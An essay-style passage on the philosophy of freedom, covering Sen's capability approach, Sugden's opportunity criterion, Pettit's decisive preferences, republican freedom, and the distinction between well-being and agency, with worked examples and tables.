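Refined descriptions also cause trouble for Property α, the rule that removing options a person did not choose should not change their choice. Under these descriptions, no choices can violate the rule, not even those of a reader who gives up The Times when the government bans every other newspaper. To see why, let S be {The Times, another paper, no paper} and let T be {The Times, no paper}.

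In the refined version, the alternatives before the ban are

(The Times)/S, (another paper)/S and (no paper)/S,

and the alternatives after it are

(The Times)/T and (no paper)/T.

The two lists have no options in common, and Property α applies only when the option chosen from the larger set is also in the smaller one. Sen concludes that the rule is of little use however we describe the options.

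This may concede too much. The reader objects to the ban, not the shorter list. If the other papers had merely sold out, the same reader might happily have bought The Times. Suppose we describe each option by the newspaper and by whether the government has banned its rivals. Reading The Times under a ban is then a different option from reading it on an ordinary day, so refusing it under the ban is not inconsistent. But reading it when every paper is in stock is the same option as reading it when some have sold out. Someone who picks it in the first case and rejects it in the second, with no other change, still breaks the rule.

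Property α still rules out some choices if we are selective about what we add to the description. But someone has to decide which features of the process a reasonable person might care about, and each new feature allows choices that would otherwise have counted as inconsistent. Effective freedom required a similar judgement about which preferences were reasonable enough to include.

### Sugden's case for larger option sets

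The economist Robert Sugden would judge economic institutions by opportunity alone. His opportunity criterion, which he defends in *The Community of Advantage*, holds that more opportunity is always in people's interest, whatever their preferences turn out to be and whether or not those preferences are consistent.

The argument starts from evidence that people's choices depend on context. The same person may value an investment differently depending on whether an adviser describes its rate of return or its final payout. Many economists treat such shifts as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden objects that this assumes each of us has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychologists have given us no reason to believe in. If such preferences don't exist, economists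 can't judge policies by how well they satisfy them. But a person with more options can still act on whichever preference they have at the time.

Sugden compares this with choosing a pension at 30. A saver doesn't know whether at 70 they will want to take a cruise, pay for social care, help their children to buy a home or leave money to stray dogs, but they can still see that a larger pension would be better than a smaller one, other things being equal. A financial adviser can tell them so without making a deep judgement about what matters in life. Sugden wants economists to advise citizens in the same way.

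The pension is a favourable example because money is easy to hold and the saver can put off deciding how to use it. Other new options require attention straight away. Sen wrote in *Inequality Reexamined* that more freedom of choice can sometimes "bemuse and befuddle" people and make their lives more wretched, and that they may then prefer fewer options. In *Rationality and Freedom*, he added that a proper assessment of freedom has to include the effects of having to choose as well as those of having more options.

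### Objections drawn from Sen

Critics have used these remarks to argue that opportunity is not enough. One of their objections concerns overload, where the number of options overwhelms the person choosing. Suppose a saver has five pension funds to choose from. The best is worth 8 to the saver, but the time and worry of comparing them takes away 1, which leaves 7. With 200 funds, the best might be worth 9, but if comparing them takes away 4, the saver is left with only 5. The saver is worse off, even though there are more funds and the best one is better. Foster sets this problem aside in a footnote by assuming that the burden of deciding among more options doesn't outweigh the benefits.

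New options can also obscure the value of the old ones. If an insurer adds a dozen similar policies, each with different exclusions, customers may find it harder to recognize the one that suits them. A new option can also change how attractive the others look. These effects may grow with the number of options, because people who find a decision difficult tend to look for cues in how the options are presented.

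The critics' deepest objection is about preferences people have never examined. Sen worries that people absorb the norms around them without thinking and learn to want only what those norms allow. If Jill has never questioned the idea that engineering is for men, opening the profession to women will do little for her. The critics conclude that people also need clear information and the ability to reflect on what they want. They recommend policies such as simplifying paperwork and teaching people how to make decisions, which don't require a government to decide what people should choose.

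### How far Sugden can answer

Sugden had already replied to an earlier version of this criticism by the economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who argued that people value a sense of agency (a feeling of competence and autonomy) as well as opportunities. He agrees that this feeling contributes a great deal to most people's well-being, but considers it one of the things people pursue by choosing among their options. Someone with two job offers, one better paid and the other more challenging, can decide how much the challenge is worth. Sugden compares agency with health, which is plainly good for people, although a theory of opportunity doesn't have to include advice on looking after it.

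Sugden also rejects the idea that people act autonomously only if they have examined and endorsed their preferences. For him, autonomy is simply the feeling of being in control of one's actions. A shopper swayed by a shop's layout is showing ordinary human psychology, and Sugden sees no reason to call that a loss of autonomy. *Taking psychology seriously* draws on self-determination theory, a psychological account of people's needs for autonomy and competence, to argue that the opportunity criterion is a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden can accept the psychology and still deny that economists should try to promote autonomy directly.

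Sugden's reply works fairly well against the objection about obscured options. He thinks most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they could approve of a regulator that makes insurers display the most important clauses prominently. Sugden requires that the people liable to make a mistake acknowledge it themselves. He contrasts this case with fuel economy rules for car manufacturers, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends on the grounds that buyers give too little attention to energy costs. Sugden thinks this argument can't justify the rules to buyers unless they agree that they give these costs too little attention.

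Overload is more difficult. Sugden says his theory covers the choice between a neighbourhood grocery and a hypermarket, so he could say that a shopper who dislikes huge ranges can go to the grocery. But the hypermarket may drive the grocery out of business, and the shopper might then have far more products to choose from but no longer be able to choose from a short list. Sugden accepts that in markets each person's opportunities grow or shrink depending on how other people use theirs.

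Dold and Rizzo used the example of a hypermarket opening in a small German town. Sugden concedes that a resident could reasonably want fewer options if they feared what the hypermarket would do to their tastes and wanted to stay away, but found the low prices impossible to resist. He also admits that he wrote relatively little about such cases in his book and was perhaps too casual in doubting that they are common. The economist Christian Schubert had objected earlier that people may want to limit their future options to develop themselves. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replied that his theory leaves room for self-development and that people wish to constrain themselves less often than Schubert suggests. If he is right that this is less common, the criterion may still be a good general guide to economic policy. But if even a few people would be better off with fewer options,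 more opportunity is not in every individual's interest.

Sugden's other concession is about people who never shop at the hypermarket. The store may change its customers' tastes, and those tastes may spread through the town, so that other residents lose some of their sense of agency without having chosen anything. Sugden says his book didn't consider this possibility. The effect resembles the pressure on Jill, since in both cases other people change what someone wants without changing that person's options. A criterion based only on option sets gives no grounds for objecting to either.

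Sugden objects that society or theorists could use Sen's capability approach to decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* concludes that this objection succeeds against a narrow reading of the approach, which Sen himself criticizes for leaving too little room for liberty, but has less force against a broad one. Sen can reply by appealing to the process aspect of freedom. The guardians who order Natasha out of the house violate her freedom even though she herself judged going out to be the ideal way to spend the evening.

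## Freedom when someone else carries out one's choices

Unlike Natasha's guardians, people often decide things for each other without violating anyone's freedom. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen imagines an unconscious accident victim who needs treatment. The doctor knows he rejects any medicine derived from cruel experiments on animals, but she thinks one such medicine would do him good. Sen says that if she withholds it because he would have refused it, she affirms his freedom, although he decides nothing and may recover less well.

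### Effective power and procedural control

The patient has effective power because things turn out as he would choose. He lacks procedural control because he does not carry out the choice himself. Most of us have both when we pick a meal from a menu, and we give up some procedural control when we act through a lawyer or a friend. Sen uses the term "indirect control" for cases like the patient's, where the outcome follows what the person would choose although someone else acts.

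Sen had already used a similar example of a patient in a 1983 article. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the philosopher Philip Pettit quotes Sen's conclusion: "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". If liberty depended only on who is in control, the patient would lose all of it on passing out, and it would make no difference to his liberty whether the doctors followed his wishes or ignored them. Sen argues in the same way that people who don't want to be mugged have more liberty when the police prevent street crime, even though the police are in control.

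Procedural control still matters. The philosopher David Enoch discusses another unconscious patient, who will die without a blood transfusion. He distinguishes two concerns about autonomy: sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation, or roughly living in line with one's own commitments. A doctor who knows what her patient cares about can avoid alienating him from it, but she can't exercise his sovereignty for him.

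Sen also distinguishes following people's wishes from promoting their well-being. A local authority might eliminate an epidemic because residents want it gone, or because its administrators think this would be good for them. Sen considers both reasons worthy, but only the first makes the residents' wishes effective. In the medicine example, the two reasons lead to different actions, because the doctor would give the medicine if she acted on her own view of the patient's well-being.

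However, Sen describes the doctor's aim as what a patient would choose "given enough knowledge and understanding". That is useful if the patient has never heard of the treatment. But a doctor who thought a patient's views on animals foolish could claim that the patient would drop them if he understood more, and then give him the medicine in the name of his freedom. Pettit partly prevents this by assuming that the imagined choice expresses what the person is like now. The doctor then has to ask what this patient would choose with his current commitments, not what a wiser man would choose. Hard cases remain, such as a refusal based on a false belief about how the company tested the medicine.

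### From a satisfied wish to a decisive one

Pettit traces Sen's view of freedom to a theorem from 1970. Sen proved that no rule for turning individual preferences into social choices can always respect both the preferences that everyone shares and a minimal form of liberty. Minimal liberty requires that at least two people each be "decisive" about something personal, such as whether to read a certain book. The theorem led to a debate about what "decisive" means. On a narrow reading, the person must have direct control by making the choice. On a broader reading, which Sen defends, indirect control also counts, so what the person would have chosen only has to determine the outcome. The theorem holds on both readings.

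Pettit agrees with Sen, but he insists that getting what one wants is not enough. Suppose the doctor never learns of the patient's views and leaves out the medicine because the hospital has run out. The patient gets what he would have wanted, but his wishes play no part in the decision. For Pettit, a person's preference is decisive only if it is satisfied because that person holds it.

A decisive preference can take effect in several ways. A helper might follow instructions the person gave in the past, or guess what the person wants, knowing that a bad guess will mean dismissal. Or the person might let someone with similar tastes choose for both of them, stepping in only if the results stop matching the person's own preference. Pettit calls this last kind of influence virtual control. His later chapter *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* (2009) adds that the distinction between active and virtual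 control is independent of that between direct and indirect control. For example, a commuter who catches the same train out of habit, but would reconsider if it kept running late, has control that is both direct and virtual.

Pettit thinks a preference must meet two requirements to be decisive. It must take effect whatever the person prefers (content-independence) and without depending on anyone's goodwill (favour-independence). To state both exactly, let R(w, g) be the result when the person wishes for w and the helper's attitude towards the person is g, and let w* and g* be the actual wish and attitude.

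- The wish is satisfied if R(w*, g*) = w*.
- Control is content-independent if R(w, g*) = w for every option w that the person might wish for.
- Control is also favour-independent if R(w, g) = w for every such wish and every attitude the helper might have.

Each condition is stricter than the one before it. A person's wish can be satisfied without that person having any control, and a person can have content-independent control merely because the helper happens to be kind.

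### Control whatever the person prefers

Pettit's argument for content-independence, which he takes from Isaiah Berlin, concerns a prisoner who would rather be outside. If getting what one wants were enough for freedom, the prisoner could become free by coming to prefer prison, while the door stayed locked. Pettit allows that we might say such a prisoner stays inside freely. But a preference that takes effect only if it is for prison is too limited to make the prisoner free. Sen's objection to valuing an option set only by its best member rests on the same idea.

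Sen is less strict than Pettit. He describes a believer whose religious practice happens to be the one the state enforces. The state would enforce it whatever the believer wanted, so the believer has no direct or indirect control over the matter. Sen still sees "a freedom of some importance" in being able to live as one prefers, especially compared with the life of a heretic facing the Inquisition. The prison argument makes this hard to accept as a claim about control, because the heretic could gain the same freedom by converting. It is more convincing as a claim about interference, because the authorities obstruct the heretic's practice and have no occasion to obstruct the believer's.

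### Control whatever the helper feels

To explain favour-independence, Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He pays for food centres, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and flights to the best foreign hospitals. The subjects can use these services or not, as they prefer, so their control is content-independent. The ruler will probably stay generous, but nothing obliges him to. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects of functioning well but lack the capability to do so.

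Pettit again argues from what people could achieve by adapting. Suppose a subject has offended the ruler and now gets nothing. If dependence on favour were compatible with freedom, the subject could become free by learning to like the ruler, flattering him or getting better at hiding things from him. Pettit thinks it absurd that people could free themselves by abasing themselves.

This argument is weaker than the one about prison. A prisoner who comes to like prison gains no options, whereas a subject who wins the ruler over gains real ones, at least for a while. People often widen their options by changing themselves, for example by overcoming a fear of flying. Pettit's better objections are that the flatterer's freedom is fragile, since the ruler could change his mind on a whim, and that the flatterer loses their dignity. He finds it repellent to imagine subjects fawning on the ruler's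 family to keep their benefits. Even someone who thinks that favour provides some freedom has good reason to want more than favour.

Pettit accepts that favour-independence comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will. He also asks whether people need capability, or only a guarantee of functioning well that they can't opt out of. He replies that any agency able to stop people opting out could presumably also stop them opting in, so they would have to stay on good terms with it. But a law can require officials to make every child attend school without letting them turn any away. The guarantee would be independent of the officials' favour even though nobody could refuse it, so objecting to it requires the separate argument for content-independence.

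### Cohen's charge of athleticism

G. A. Cohen, one of the critics who would look at what people achieve, accused Sen of having an "athletic" image of the person. On his reading of Sen, life goes well only insofar as people actively secure the good things in it. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, reports Cohen's counterexamples, which are benefits that people receive without doing anything. Food nourishes babies who don't feed themselves. Sunlight or living in a place without malaria can improve adults' health, and a drip can nourish a patient who is lying still. Cohen wanted a measure of everything that goods do for people, whether or not the people take part.

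Olsaretti (2005) summarizes the charge as a dilemma. Either Sen's definition of freedom is too broad, because it includes benefits that people had no part in, or his view of well-being is too active.

Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism and that Cohen had been misled by words such as "capability" and "achieving". Other people's choices can greatly help someone live as they would like, and public policy can expand what people are able to do. Cohen still thought that Sen kept finding freedom in cases where people merely happened to get what they wanted.

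Pettit's requirements help Sen here because they separate decisive preferences from those satisfied by luck. In the police example, Pettit assumes that almost everyone wants safe streets and that the police act for that reason. If the police stopped doing so, citizens would force them to change. Each citizen therefore has some virtual control without having to act. But this control works only for wishes that most people share. A resident with unusual views about policing could not expect the police to follow them, so one person's control falls well short of content-independence. Pettit says that such institutions may provide only a modest, collective form of freedom.

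Indirect control doesn't cover Cohen's example of babies. A newborn benefits from being well fed but has no views on nutrition for its parents to follow, so Cohen seems to be right that some benefits involve no freedom.

Begon accepts this but denies that it threatens the capability approach. If capability is a goal for public policy, it doesn't have to cover everything that makes a life go well. We can welcome sunshine we did nothing to bring about and still want a government to do more than satisfy our wishes by coincidence. A liberal government should respect people as agents who set their own ends, which on Begon's view means giving them control. Like Pettit, Begon counts having decisive preferences as control, so a doctor who follows an unconscious patient's wishes still respects the patient's freedom.

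Begon's position requires people to have control over which opportunities exist, as well as over whether to use them. Olsaretti considers it implausible that we should aim to give people control over whether there is malaria around them when we could simply eradicate it. Begon accepts this implication. But most people at risk of malaria would probably care far more about eradicating it than about having a say in the decision, so Begon's account works better as a reason to consult people about such policies than as a description of what people gain from them.

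### The disabled person's three cases

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. The slave of a kind master is still a slave. Pettit reads Sen's theory as agreeing with this. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen replies with three cases about a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help:

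1. Nobody helps her, so she stays at home.
2. Helpers are always there to take her out whenever she wants, either because a social security system provides them or because they are volunteers with goodwill.
3. She has well-paid servants who take her out whenever she wants and have to obey her.

The woman with volunteers or public helpers is in much the same position as the woman with servants in terms of capability, since both can go out whenever they like. On the republican view, as Sen understands it, neither the woman with volunteers or public helpers nor the woman who gets no help is free to go out. Sen thinks this would be a huge gap in a theory of justice, since it would mean that social security could never make a disabled person freer.

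He makes the same point about schools. Parents who can't set up a school of their own depend on public policy, but a new school still gives their children a freedom to be educated that the children would otherwise lack. He also cites Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor, who decreed that anyone could adopt whatever religion pleased them. This gave effective freedom to the many subjects who had faced discrimination for not being Muslim, although they could not have stopped Akbar if he had decided differently. Unlike the believer who happens to share the state's religion, Akbar's subjects could follow their preference whatever it was, so their freedom lacked only favour-independence.

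Sen grants that the republican view captures a real difference between volunteers and obedient servants, which the capability approach misses. He sees no need to choose between the two theories because he thinks freedom has several distinct aspects, including capability, independence from others' power and the absence of actual interference.

His reply is less effective against public provision than he suggests, because his second case combines volunteers, who can stop helping whenever they like, with an agency that has a legal duty to send helpers. Pettit objects to favours that the giver may withdraw at pleasure, so he could count a legal right to help as a source of freedom. In *A Life of One's Own*, De Wispelaere and Casassas apply republican ideas to disability and consider the power of the state as well as that of individuals. Even with a legal right to help, a woman who no longer depends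 on her neighbours may still depend on a caseworker with wide discretion to reassess her needs.

Sen's objection still applies in the case of the volunteers. A woman whose neighbours take her out whenever she asks has something that a woman stuck at home lacks, and it seems natural to call it freedom. Pettit could say that she has better prospects of getting out, but so would a woman whose neighbours dragged her outdoors every day against her will. To describe what the volunteers provide, we need to mention that the first woman goes out when she wants to, which is what capability measures.

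Begon agrees with Pettit about how much the difference between volunteers and servants matters. People can't plan their lives around help that may stop, and making them win favor to get it fails to respect them as agents. To avoid ethical worries about employing servants, Begon suggests replacing them with machines that do the same job. Machines also can't resign, as the servants in Sen's third case could, but the woman would then depend on whoever maintains them.

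The two theories may be easier to combine than this dispute implies. *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* argues that they converge once the list of capabilities includes self-respect and dignity, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's does. A woman who has to flatter her helpers would then lose one capability to keep another. But a woman with tactful and devoted volunteers might keep her self-respect and still have no way to stop them from leaving, so adding these capabilities would not account for every kind of dependence.

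### Four questions about any helper

We can use these arguments to examine any arrangement in which one party acts for another:

1. Does the result follow the person's wish?
2. Would it follow a different wish?
3. Could the helper withdraw at will?
4. Can the person take the decision back?

The best answer is no to the third question and yes to the others. The fourth question is about procedural control. Suppose a client's lawyer must manage her money exactly as she wishes and has no right to resign, but the client can never cancel the arrangement. Her wishes about how to invest the money are decisive in Pettit's sense, but her wish to manage it herself is not.

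| Helper | Follows the wish? | Would follow a different wish? | Could withdraw at will? | Can the person take the decision back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that enforces the believer's own religion | Yes, by luck | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor who respects the patient's refusal | Yes | Yes, if she would treat a patient who accepted the medicine | Not if the law requires her to respect refusals | Only once he wakes |
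| Volunteers who take the disabled woman out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public helpers she has a legal right to | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lawyer with permanent authority | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The second question is the hardest to answer by observation. A helper who follows a person's wishes can look exactly like one who would have done the same thing anyway. The difference shows when the person changes their mind or wants something the helper would not have chosen for them. Sen's doctor withholds a medicine she believes would help, which is good evidence that the patient's wishes guide her. A carer, trustee or AI assistant that has only received requests it would have favoured anyway has given no such evidence.

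## Freedom to achieve well-being and freedom to pursue one's own goals

An accident victim who rejects any medicine derived from cruel experiments may recover less well, but he gets something he cares about more than his health. Sen considers both the well-being and the agency of a person, and for each he separates what the person achieves from what they are free to achieve, which gives four categories.

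| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | How well the person's own life goes | How far the person's goals of every kind succeed |
| Freedom | How good a life the person could choose to have | How far the person could advance those goals |

Well-being achievement consists of functionings, such as good health, and well-being freedom is the capability to achieve them.

Agency covers everything a person is trying to bring about. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, gives examples that include being well nourished, seeing one's children do well, owning a sports car, protecting the environment and the demise of one's enemies. People's own well-being is normally one of their goals, but achieving their other goals can raise or lower it. High agency achievement also doesn't show that a person's goals were admirable.

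Sen defines agency freedom in slightly different ways. In the Dewey Lectures, quoted in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being* (Hicks, 2004), it is the freedom to pursue whatever goals the person regards as important. In the 1993 statement that Frontline reproduces, the goals are those the person has reasons to adopt, which is a stricter condition. Suppose a young man has absorbed his family's feud with the neighbours and thinks it vital to ruin them. The power to ruin them adds to his agency freedom under the first definition, but under the second it does so only if he has reason to pursue the feud, which somebody has to judge.

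### One doctor in all four cells

In *Inequality Reexamined*, Sen imagines a doctor who would give up her own comfort to work in a very poor country but can't afford to go. Then she comes into some money. We can call her Maya and score each life open to her in two ways, by how good it is for her and by how far it advances all her goals.

At first she can only practise at home, which scores 9 for her well-being and 5 for her goals. With the money, she could live even better at home, for scores of 10 and 6. Or she could go to the poor country, where she would live in worse conditions but save many more lives, for scores of 5 and 9. She goes. If we measure each freedom by the best score within her reach, which is crude but good enough here, the four cells change as follows:

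| | Before the money | After she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being freedom | 9 | 10 |
| Well-being achievement | 9 | 5 |
| Agency freedom | 5 | 9 |
| Agency achievement | 5 | 9 |

Both of Maya's freedoms have grown, yet her well-being has nearly halved. She could have stayed at home and lived better than ever, so nothing has gone wrong. Someone who monitored only her well-being would conclude that the money had harmed her. She is now badly housed and often ill, and her employer might be able to do something about that, but anyone who monitored only the success of her goals would overlook these problems.

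### The cost of being able to help

Maya's well-being fell because of what she chose, but the comfortable life was still open to her. In other cases, gaining agency freedom reduces well-being freedom too. Sen's examples include people who gain the power to rescue someone in ways that leave them worse off themselves.

Suppose a stranger is drowning in a river while a woman eats lunch on the bank. In one version, he is out of sight around a bend. She has a pleasant lunch, which scores 9 for her well-being, but the man dies, and she would very much have wanted him to live, so the score for her goals is only 2. In the other version, she can see him and is able to swim out. If she does, she saves him but injures her shoulder, which scores 4 for her well-being and 8 for her goals. If she stays on the bank, she has to live with having watched him drown, and the scores are 3 and 1.

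Being able to help raises her agency freedom from 2 to 8. It also lowers her well-being freedom from 9 to 4, because no choice now gives her an untroubled afternoon. She can still sit and eat her sandwich, but her capability set includes ways of being as well as things to do, and it no longer includes eating lunch with an easy mind.

*Rethinking human well-being* (Giri, 2000) quotes a later passage in which Sen argues that people can't be responsible for doing something unless they have the freedom to do it. Once they have that freedom, they have a duty to consider whether to use it. The woman who could not see the river did not have this duty, because she did not have the freedom.

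The grid doesn't settle what she should do. Bellido Flores (2024), in *Las nociones de agencia, bienestar y libertad*, treats the conflict as a moral dilemma, since promoting one side of a person may reduce the other. He looks for an answer in Sen's broad form of consequentialism. Utilitarians would add up the effects on everyone's utility, while Sen would also consider the acts themselves and the chooser's position and responsibilities. The woman on the bank can then give weight to being the only one able to reach the man.

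### Why neither freedom contains the other

People normally count their own well-being among their goals, so agency freedom would seem to include well-being freedom. Keleher reports that the philosopher David Crocker draws a similar picture with three nested circles. The largest contains all the choices a person might make, the next those that affect the person's well-being, and the smallest those that affect the person's standard of living.

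The circles are a good guide to which choices fall under which heading, but we can't use them to infer one kind of freedom from the other. Agency freedom gives a person's well-being only as much weight as that person gives it. A mother may have learned to think of her own hunger as unimportant and want only to see her sons fed. If they are well fed, she is achieving her goal, and she may have considerable power to keep them fed, but we still wouldn't know whether she could get enough to eat herself.

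People who achieve modest goals may still be hungry, just as the disabled bicycle owner was content but lacked transport. If agency were the only measure, people who had stopped asking for anything could appear to be doing very well.

Well-being freedom can't substitute for agency freedom either. Two countries might offer equally good food, housing and medical care, while only one lets its citizens campaign against a war abroad. The other country's ban may have little effect on how well people can live if the war doesn't touch their lives, but it matters a great deal to those who want the war to end.

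### Sympathy and commitment

Caring about other people can affect either side of the grid. In a 1976 lecture, Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy if hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, whereas you show commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. He called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because people who act on it are relieving their own pain or adding to their own pleasure.

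*The Standard of Living* connects this distinction to the difference between agency and well-being. Leaving commitments out of everything a person achieves as an agent gives the person's well-being. Also leaving out sympathies and any other influence from outside the person's own life gives their standard of living. Sen finds the second step in a rock edict of the emperor Asoka from the third century BC. According to the edict, a misfortune that befalls people's friends and relations injures them too, even if they are well provided for themselves. Sen would say that such a misfortune lowers their well-being but not their standard of living.

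In Maya's case, suppose that worse housing, illness and danger lower her standard of living by 7, while the pleasure of seeing her patients recover adds 2 to her well-being. Her well-being then falls from 10 to 5. Because she loses overall, Sen would class her move as commitment. If the pleasure were worth 8, her well-being would rise by 1, and he would class the same move as sympathy.

Sen uses the words slightly differently here than in the earlier lecture. He notes that he now sorts actions mainly by their effects on the person, not by the person's motives. Maya might end up better off even though she had gone purely because she thought it right. Someone who looked only at the effects could then wrongly conclude that she went for her own benefit.

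### Goals that succeed without one's help

People's goals often succeed because of what others do. Sen distinguishes realized agency success, which requires only that the goal comes about, from instrumental agency success, which requires the person to play some part in bringing it about. Keleher illustrates this with someone who wants peace in two countries but takes part in negotiations in only one. If the violence ends in both, both outcomes are realized agency successes, but only the one the person helped negotiate is also an instrumental success.

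Keleher thinks Sen is wrong to count every realized success as an agency achievement. Suppose Alex wants chocolate cake, and Bailey bakes one after picking up the wrong packet of cake mix. Or suppose Bailey believes Alex is on a diet and bakes the cake to ruin the diet. Alex gets the cake in both cases but has no indirect control, because Alex's wish is not Bailey's reason for baking it. According to Bellido Flores, Crocker also denies that mere success can be a form of agency, because it lacks participation, autonomy and freedom from interference.

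The cake example makes the objection look stronger than it is, because it matters little whether Alex gets any. Someone who wants a war to end usually does not need to be the person who ends it. If we counted only instrumental success, a campaigner whose petition shortened one war by a day would have achieved something, but would have achieved nothing more if every other war ended without the campaigner's help. Most campaigners would find this a strange way to measure their cause's progress.

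Some goals do include one's own part in achieving them. Maya may want patients to be cured and also want to treat them herself. A rival clinic that cured them all would then achieve the first goal and defeat the second. Sen needs both kinds of success to describe this. Keleher's objection still counts against treating realized success as a sign of power. When a war ends by itself, a person who hoped for peace gets what they wanted, but we learn nothing about what they could have brought about.

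### What each cell is for

Sen gives the cells different weight depending on the purpose of the assessment. When assessing what people can expect from their society, as with poverty relief or public health care, he puts well-being first. For responsible adults, that means well-being freedom, since they may have reasons to turn down what is offered. For young children, who can't yet make such decisions responsibly, well-being achievement is a better measure, such as whether they are actually eating.

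Society does not owe the same support to people's other goals, and an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon helps to explain why. A man would willingly go without decent food to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is weaker than his claim to help with getting enough to eat. If public support were based on agency goals, people with the most expensive ambitions could demand the most, and a hungry person who asked for little would receive little help.

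Agency freedom matters most when we think of people as responsible choosers. Hicks cites Sen's contrast between an agent, who acts and brings about change, and a patient, whom others act upon, even if for the patient's benefit. A government can feed people well and still treat them as patients. Agency also affects well-being, sometimes other people's. Hicks notes that when women gain agency, their children in particular tend to be better off, so even a government that cares only about well-being has a reason to promote agency.

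Society still owes its members something on the agency side of this division. Keleher points out that Sen asks governments and other institutions to protect and promote both kinds of freedom. The man with the monument has a strong claim that nobody should forbid him to build it, though no strong claim to free marble. The freedoms to worship, vote and protest serve goals that may do nothing for the well-being of the person who pursues them, and societies can secure these freedoms without paying for every project.

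### Whether success is already part of well-being

On one common view, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. If that is right, Maya's success in the poor country is itself a benefit to her. Her well-being there is then close to 9 rather than 5, and the agency column repeats the well-being column.

Sen replies that people want things for many reasons, such as national pride, the glory of their football team or the benefit of a great-aunt, and any effect on their own well-being may be secondary. He accepts that failure can hurt whatever the goal was, because disappointment and frustration are bad for people. But how much it hurts need not match how much they wanted to succeed. Maya might care more about ending malaria than about anything else and still stay cheerful after setbacks because of her temperament, while a colleague who cares much less might be deeply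 distressed by them.

The view that getting what one wants is the same as doing well also makes self-sacrifice hard to describe. People who die for a cause may be doing what they most want to do. On this view they have given up nothing on balance, although their friends would say they had sacrificed a great deal.

A defender of the view could count only desires about one's own life. Maya's wish for a world without malaria would then not affect her well-being, but her wish to be healthy would. This version is more plausible and is close to Sen's position, because it separates goals about the person's own life from other goals.

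Long projects are harder to classify as well-being or agency. Suppose Maya spends thirty years building up a hospital, and it closes a week after she dies. Some people would say her life went less well than if the hospital had survived, although she never knew. Sen can count running a good hospital as a functioning, so the work she did while alive contributes to her well-being. The closure seems to belong under agency, since it changes nothing about how she lived. Anyone who disagrees will draw the line elsewhere, which Sen allows. On either account, the hospital's success and Maya's health are still different things.

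### Whether the separation is too sharp

Giri objects that Sen treats helping others mainly as a sacrifice, when it can also nurture the person who helps. He quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who says that someone who recognizes other people's interests, even against their own, doesn't really sacrifice themselves but "becomes a larger self". Giri thinks concern for others should be an integral part of pursuing well-being. He finds a rigid separation between the two in Sen's earlier work, and thinks Sen quietly softened it in *Development as Freedom* (1999) by including sympathy in self-interest.

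There is little evidence that Sen changed his mind. *The Standard of Living* (1985) already says that reducing another person's misery may make one "feel – and indeed be – better off", and treats this as a gain in one's own well-being. Giri himself quotes a 1993 essay in which Sen says that a person's well-being can be "other-regarding", as long as the concern for others works through some feature of the person's own life. Sen's position in 1999 looks much the same.

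Sen can also agree that helping others is often good for the helper. He only has to deny that it always is. A daughter who gives up her job to nurse her father may become exhausted and isolated. She may also grow as a person, and Sen can count that as a gain in her well-being. But if we define well-being so that every act of devotion increases it, we can no longer say that she is worse off, and officials who would rather not pay for a nurse would have an excuse not to help her.

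Giri is more convincing when he says that Sen takes the self for granted. Sen asks whether people are free to pursue their goals and whether they have reason to hold them. He says less about how people come to care about strangers, or what self-criticism and self-development that takes. This is a gap in Sen's account of how people move between pursuing their own well-being and pursuing wider goals, but filling it would not require merging well-being and agency.

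### Nussbaum's case for one distinction

Nussbaum accepts Sen's distinction between capabilities and functionings but does not use his distinction between agency and well-being. According to Keleher, she gives two reasons. She doubts that the second distinction makes anything clearer, because a person who has the capability to do something is already free to choose it and to achieve it. She also worries that readers who know the word "well-being" from utilitarianism may take it to mean a passive state of satisfaction and conclude that all the activity in Sen's theory belongs to agency.

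Keleher answers the second worry by saying that philosophers and economists already use many technical terms that need explaining, such as Mill's "utility", and that explaining one more is a small burden if the distinction is useful. But she largely agrees with Nussbaum that the distinction isn't needed. Agency freedom can be treated as part of capability, and agency achievements can be treated as the functionings that a person chooses autonomously and achieves freely. For example, someone who fasts exercises agency by choosing not to eat, unlike someone who starves.

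Crocker thinks that Nussbaum's simpler approach leaves people too little to decide. Her version lists central capabilities that every constitution should guarantee. Sen lets each community decide, through democratic discussion, which capabilities matter and how much. On Crocker's reading, Nussbaum lets communities decide only how to specify and implement an ideal that a philosopher has already given them.

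Keleher replies that the list is less rigid than this suggests. Nussbaum revised it over years of cross-cultural discussion, describes it as open to challenge, and allows for additions and deletions. It also guarantees only the freedom to function in the listed ways, so a citizen with enough food may still fast, and may pursue goals that are not on the list.

This is a good defence of the list, but it doesn't show that Nussbaum's single distinction can fully replace Sen's two. Her list does specify what society owes its members, so she doesn't need a separate category of well-being freedom to explain why a hungry man has a stronger claim to food than to a monument.

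Maya's choice is harder to describe in Nussbaum's terms. Practising comfortably at home and working in the poor country are both combinations of functionings, and Maya has the capability for either. To say what she gave up, we have to add that one is better for her and the other is better according to her own values. Nussbaum could add that, but she would then be comparing the options in terms of well-being and agency. Her scheme also has no obvious place for the end of a distant war that Maya hoped for but had no part in, because the war's end isn't something Maya does or is. Keleher wouldn't consider this a gap, since she doesn't count such successes as agency. But anyone who wants to know how far the world has turned out as Maya hoped will need to count the war's end.

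## How an option-maximizing assistant measures and enlarges options

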